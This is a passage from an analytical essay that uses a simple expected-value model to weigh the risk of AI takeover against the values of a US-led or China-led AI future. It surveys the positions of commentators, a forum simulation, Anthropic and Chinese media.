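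Critics such as Ding answer that the chip controls meant to lengthen the lead undermine cooperation. Two Chinese ministries opposed the rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the two countries must manage such disputes to keep relations from getting worse. Xi still met Trump and asked for coordination on AI safety, so the controls haven't stopped the talks, though they may have prevented deeper cooperation.

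Anthropic's argument is weaker on whether the leader would want to negotiate. CBS News reported that Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A bigger lead might make China more willing to negotiate but the United States less willing.

History supports both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But in 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five of America's, partly because it couldn't afford to compete with American shipyards. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

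In the race model, a common safety minimum helps more when the race is close. With the figures in the table above, it raises the leader's safety by 0.575 when the lead is 0.1, but by only 0.25 when the lead is 0.6. A close race also makes cheating easier. If the leader is as safe as it can be while staying ahead of a follower that complies, then at any lead up to 0.4 the follower can overtake it by dropping just below the minimum of 0.6. At a lead of 0.6, the follower would have to drop below 0.4, and inspectors would be more likely to notice such a large violation.

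A large lead therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but less valuable. Anthropic's advice makes the most sense if inspection stays poor. Better inspection would also help enforce an agreement, without making China more hostile. It will take years to develop, so the two governments have good reason to start testing it together before they agree on any limits.

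## How do the two sides compare on one scale?

Without an agreement that binds both countries, anyone who prefers one leader has to weigh a possible gain in safety against a possible loss in values. A short expected-value formula puts both on the same scale. Its numbers are illustrative, and its main use is to show how large the gain or loss must be to outweigh the other.

Give a future ruined by AI takeover the value 0, and a future that escapes takeover under the home leader the value 1. Three quantities then matter:

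- p is the chance of catastrophe if the home country leads.
- g is the reduction in that chance that a better-coordinated foreign leader would bring.
- d is the share of the future's value lost if the foreign leader's values prevail.

Home leadership is worth 1 − p, so foreign leadership is preferable only if

(1 − p + g)(1 − d) > 1 − p, which simplifies to d < g/(1 − p + g).

For an American reader, the home country is the United States and the foreign leader is China. If the probability of AI takeover under American leadership (p) is 0.2 and Chinese coordination would halve it, the reduction in risk (g) is 0.1. Chinese leadership is then better only if the fraction of value lost to worse values (d) is below about 0.11. If p is 0.5 and g is 0.2, d can be as high as 0.29. The more likely takeover is, the larger the loss of value one should accept for the same g, because bad values only do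 harm if there is no takeover.

The table gives the highest acceptable d for other cases.

| Chance of catastrophe at home (p) | Foreign leader removes a quarter of the risk | Half of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The last column equals p, so someone who thinks d is larger than p can't prefer the foreign leader, however well it coordinates its developers. For example, if you put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and think Chinese leadership would reduce the future's value by a fifth, you can decide against Chinese leadership without knowing anything about Chinese regulators.

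Estimating d is hard because it is an average over very different futures. Suppose Chinese leadership brings a 10 per cent chance of permanent party rule everywhere, which would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value, and that every other outcome would destroy 2 per cent. Then d is about 0.10, just low enough in the first example. If the chance of permanent rule is 20 per cent, d is about 0.18, which is too high. Nobody can forecast permanent rule precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

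Some futures might also be worse than extinction. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* considers the risk of enormous suffering far worse than the risk of human extinction. If Chinese leadership added a 1 per cent chance of a future worth −10, that alone would add 0.11 to d.

The answer also depends on where the reader lives. Suppose someone in Jakarta thinks that American values would lose 10 per cent of the future's value and Chinese values 15 per cent. With p at 0.2 and g at 0.1, she values American leadership at 0.72 and Chinese leadership at 0.765. An American who agrees with her about China, but thinks American values would lose nothing, values American leadership at 0.8 and so prefers it.

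### Does a many-polar world favour China?

SoerenMind's third premise in *Favoring China in the AI race* is that Chinese leadership does less harm when many actors share the future. To test this, let w be the leader's share of influence over the future and c the share of the world's developers that it controls. The loss from its values becomes wd. But the leader can coordinate only the developers it controls, so the safety benefit becomes cg, and foreign leadership is preferable if

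(1 − p + cg)(1 − wd) > 1 − p.

With p at 0.2, g at 0.1 and d at 0.3, home leadership is worth 0.8.

| Leader's influence (w) | Developers it controls (c) | Value of foreign leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.630 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.846 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.771 |

SoerenMind's argument holds in the second row, where China has a fifth of the influence but controls every developer. In a world with many independent powers, though, other powers would presumably control many of the developers, so dispersing power reduces the benefit as well as the harm. If c and w are always equal, the highest acceptable d rises only from 0.11 when one country has everything to 0.125 as its share approaches zero.

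The premise therefore holds only if China controls a far larger share of dangerous AI development than of the future. This could happen if all the most dangerous projects were Chinese while nuclear weapons and strong foreign governments kept Beijing from imposing its politics abroad. But American developers, who are currently ahead, would have to stop or fall far behind. Releasing open-weight models wouldn't meet the condition either, because it would spread influence widely but leave Beijing unable to supervise the foreigners who download and modify them.

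The formula also assumes that any influence China doesn't hold would be used as well as the home country would use it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, doubts this in a comment on OscarD's essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025). He finds it very scary that Western subcultures might break away into AI-powered societies or space colonies, each with vast computing power and its own rules. If he is right, a world with many centers of power would also be dangerous.

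American leaders tend to assume the opposite extreme. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both remarks imply that w is close to 1. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

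This second point links w to p, because AI that could give one country power over all others is also the AI most likely to escape its developers. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and foreign coordination still halves it, the highest acceptable d triples to 0.33. So the winner's values and a reduction in risk probably become more important together, and raising only one of them in the formula would be a mistake.

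### What the formula leaves out

The risk of war would reduce the value of foreign leadership in much the same way as bad values would. If a Chinese lead added a chance h of a war as destructive as an AI takeover, the value of Chinese leadership would be multiplied by 1 − h. In the first example, a d of 0.05 would allow an h of only about 0.06. But h could also be negative, meaning that a Chinese lead would make such a war less likely. OscarD calls the effect of a lead on the risk of war "murky", since a country far behind might see that it would lose, or might become desperate.

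The formula also leaves out the dangerous period in which the lead changes hands. Suppose the risk of takeover is 60 per cent if somebody finishes transformative AI while the two countries are level, and 10 per cent once China is safely ahead. If there is a 20 per cent chance of finishing during the changeover, the total risk is 20 per cent, the same as under American leadership, so the benefit of better coordination is lost even if d is zero.

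Few policies would change which country leads. According to Erich Grunewald, a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the more realistic choice is between American AGI with China six to 12 months behind and American AGI with China three to six months behind.

Someone persuaded by SoerenMind could prefer a Chinese leader and still be right to oppose helping China catch up. For example, loosening chip controls might raise the chance of Chinese leadership from 5 to 15 per cent. It might also shorten the American lead in the cases where the United States stays ahead, raising the risk there from 20 to 22 per cent. Even if the risk under Chinese leadership were only 10 per cent and Chinese values made the outcome no worse, the expected value would fall from 0.805 to 0.798.

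The sign of g is also uncertain. Coordination between developers is only one influence on safety, and a country could coordinate its developers well around poor safety practices. Jackson Wagner, another commenter in the same discussion, argued in 2025 that one should ask whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leader would do with one. He thought Chinese laboratories had hardly considered alignment.

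Some testimony supports the other side. A commenter on OscarD's essay reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, met a member of China's Politburo who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously. Hinton came away thinking that China was more likely to act than the United States. One conversation with a visiting scientist is weak evidence, since officials have reason to sound responsible. But a Politburo member is much closer to the decision than the people who usually comment on it.

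If d is fixed, only the average of g matters. A 40 per cent chance that Chinese leadership lowers the risk by ten points and a 60 per cent chance that it raises the risk by ten points give an average g of −0.02. When the average is negative, even a small loss of value rules out Chinese leadership.

The formula also assumes that one country leads throughout the decisive period. Anthropic wants the United States far ahead, but it warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. A country might lead while the first dangerous systems appear and lose the lead before anyone's values become permanent. In that case, g and d would depend on different countries.

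Finally, the expected-value calculation omits moral limits, so a large enough gain in safety can outweigh any amount of repression. Someone who believes it is always wrong to help a government persecute a minority won't accept that trade, whatever the value of d, but can still care about survival and support safety rules at home. OscarD takes a fairly utilitarian view and values rights and democracy only for their effects on welfare, but acknowledges that valuing them for their own sake would make a Chinese-led future look considerably worse.

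Others think extinction is so much worse than bad government that the comparison is hardly worth making. Unless they fear futures worse than extinction, they can treat d as zero and need to know only whether g is positive.

### Has anyone estimated these numbers?

The most explicit estimate comes from a simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It sets the average risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if the United States wins a race and 20 per cent if China does. If humanity survives, it assigns a value of 1 to a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure, 0.95 to an American victory and 0.8 to a Chinese one. In the terms used here, g is −0.1 and d is about 0.16. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe, an American victory is worth 0.855 and a Chinese one 0.64.

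In the simulation, if the United States stays out of the race, China hurries less, so the risk falls to 15 per cent and the value of survival rises to 0.85. The expected value is then 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 for racing.

This comparison is very sensitive to the United States' chance of winning the race. The simulation assumes that China is a year behind, but it draws each country's arrival date separately from a distribution that covers decades. The one-year lead therefore has little effect, and on these inputs the United States wins only about 53 per cent of the races. The author noticed the problem and expected it to have only a slight effect on the results. But if the United States won 90 per cent of the time, racing would be worth about 0.83 and its advantage over staying out would be more than three times as large.

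The same flaw affects the simulation's most hopeful finding. Besides racing or staying out, the United States could try to persuade China to join the consortium, which is worth 0.98 after allowing for risk. The simulation used a 10 per cent chance of success, which made persuasion slightly worse than racing, and a 20 per cent chance, which made it better. The break-even chance on those inputs is about 12 per cent, but it rises to about 43 per cent if the United States would win 90 per cent of races.

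The inputs are guesses, and the author personally puts the risk of catastrophe at about 55 per cent rather than 10. The simulation is still useful because anyone who disagrees can change a specific number. It also suggests that the comparison should include the possibility of cooperation, since the consortium is worth more than victory by either country.

Most other estimates are less complete. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* attributes perhaps two fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover and three fifths to a worse future if humanity keeps control. This gives the ratio between the two harms but not their size. If p is 0.2, the ratio is consistent with a four-percentage-point increase in the risk and a d of about 0.08, or with a 20-point increase and a d of 0.5.

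In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt clarifies that he thinks spending about 5 per cent more on safety than short-term commercial interest would justify might leave a 50 per cent risk of takeover. That is still a terrible risk, but if such a small sacrifice turns a poor chance of avoiding takeover into a reasonable one, g could be large in either direction, depending on which country's developers were willing to make it.

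Stein-Perlman's impression in 2023 was that leading American laboratories were "a lot" safer than leading Chinese ones, which implies a strongly negative g. He also thought Chinese control of powerful AI would be "moderately" worse, but that this difference mattered less than safety.

### Who disagrees about what?

The table compares the main positions on two quantities. Few proponents give numbers, so all entries except the simulation's figures are inferences from their writing.

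| Position | Effect of Chinese leadership on safety (g) | Loss from its values (d) | Preferred leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Favoring China in the AI race* | Positive | Small in a many-polar world | Possibly China |
| LessWrong author, June 2026 | Possibly positive | Small | Ambivalent |
| Wei Dai | Not his reason | Around zero, perhaps negative | Torn, perhaps China |
| Jeffrey Ding | Unclear | Limited in the near term | Doesn't choose |
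| Forum simulation | −0.1 | 0.16 | United States |
| Stein-Perlman | Strongly negative | Moderate | United States |
| OscarD | Negative | Large | United States |
| Anthropic | Zero or negative | Very large | United States |

Anthropic calls the prospect of the CCP leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". Its CEO, Amodei, now also thinks the current pace is too dangerous, so he rates both p and d high. He writes that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. The New Indian Express objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

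That objection concerns a factual question about what makes a laggard slow down. The newspaper describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one possible outcome is "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. If real governments behave that way, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more for safety than another round of export controls, and Amodei could accept this without having a better opinion of the CCP.

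Ding's dispute with Anthropic is also mostly about facts. In ChinAI, he points out that in January 2025 Amodei predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, while the company's newer paper gives 2028. He jokes that the technology is always two years away from being two years away. He also rejects the choice between only two scenarios, though he shares the concern about surveillance. If he came to believe that AI would transform armies and governments by 2028, he would have much less reason to disagree with Anthropic about the stakes.

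Chinese state media object to the framing. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argues that the company should have advocated dialogue and cooperation instead of tougher measures to slow China. One can accept this claim about what cooperation could achieve without preferring Chinese leadership.

OscarD and SoerenMind agree that central control could reduce racing between Chinese developers, but disagree about how much. OscarD thinks the effect is "relatively weak" and that other factors outweigh it, because China has fewer people who understand the risks of misaligned AI and would probably have only a narrow lead. OscarD also expects a Chinese-led future to miss most of the value that humanity could achieve. If that put d above one half relative to an American-led future, the risk at home would have to exceed 50 per cent for even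 perfect Chinese coordination to compensate.

The value of d depends on how a foreign-led future compares with an American-led one. If the foreign-led future would achieve a tenth of what is possible and the American-led one an eighth, d is just 0.2, even though a tenth sounds very bad on its own. The Forum simulation's fairly small d partly reflects its author's expectation that nearly all governments will do badly at realising humanity's long-term potential.

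Wei Dai questions whether d is positive. He might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future, despite his family's history with the CCP, although he considers both possibilities incredibly risky. One of his reasons is that the belief that people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West, and AI could make it possible for a government to carry out such punishment.

David Althaus, who helped run a survey on this, replied with results that point the other way. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements such as wanting to create a system of unbearable, endless pain for those who deserve it, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The sample was 1,084 people in several countries, after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese answers were still noisier. Clare Harris,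 who analysed the survey, replied that random clicking would very rarely meet their strict definition of endorsement. The results weaken Wei Dai's argument about Western beliefs, but neither government would necessarily build its citizens' views on punishment into its AI.

We can separate facts from values by asking whether two people who accept the same forecasts would still disagree. Suppose both put p at 0.2, g at 0.1 and the chance of permanent party rule everywhere at 20 per cent, with no other losses. One thinks life under that rule would be 90 per cent as good as under American leadership, so her d is 0.02 and Chinese leadership is worth 0.88. The other thinks permanent dictatorship is no better than extinction, so his d is 0.2 and Chinese leadership is worth 0.72. Better evidence about Chinese regulators wouldn't make them agree unless it changed g considerably.

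People's stated reasons may not show which kind of disagreement they have. One commenter in the discussion of China and existential risk has repeatedly heard the same person cite takeover risk in one setting and Chinese values in another, and suspects that people give whichever reason will persuade the listener. Another commenter suggests that some of the preference for America is simply national feeling.

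Arguments about how bad party rule would be therefore often don't affect which country's leadership someone should prefer. If g is zero or negative, anyone who thinks Chinese values are even slightly worse than American ones should prefer American leadership, whether they put d at 0.05 or 0.9. The size of d can change the choice only for people who think Chinese leadership would make AI safer.
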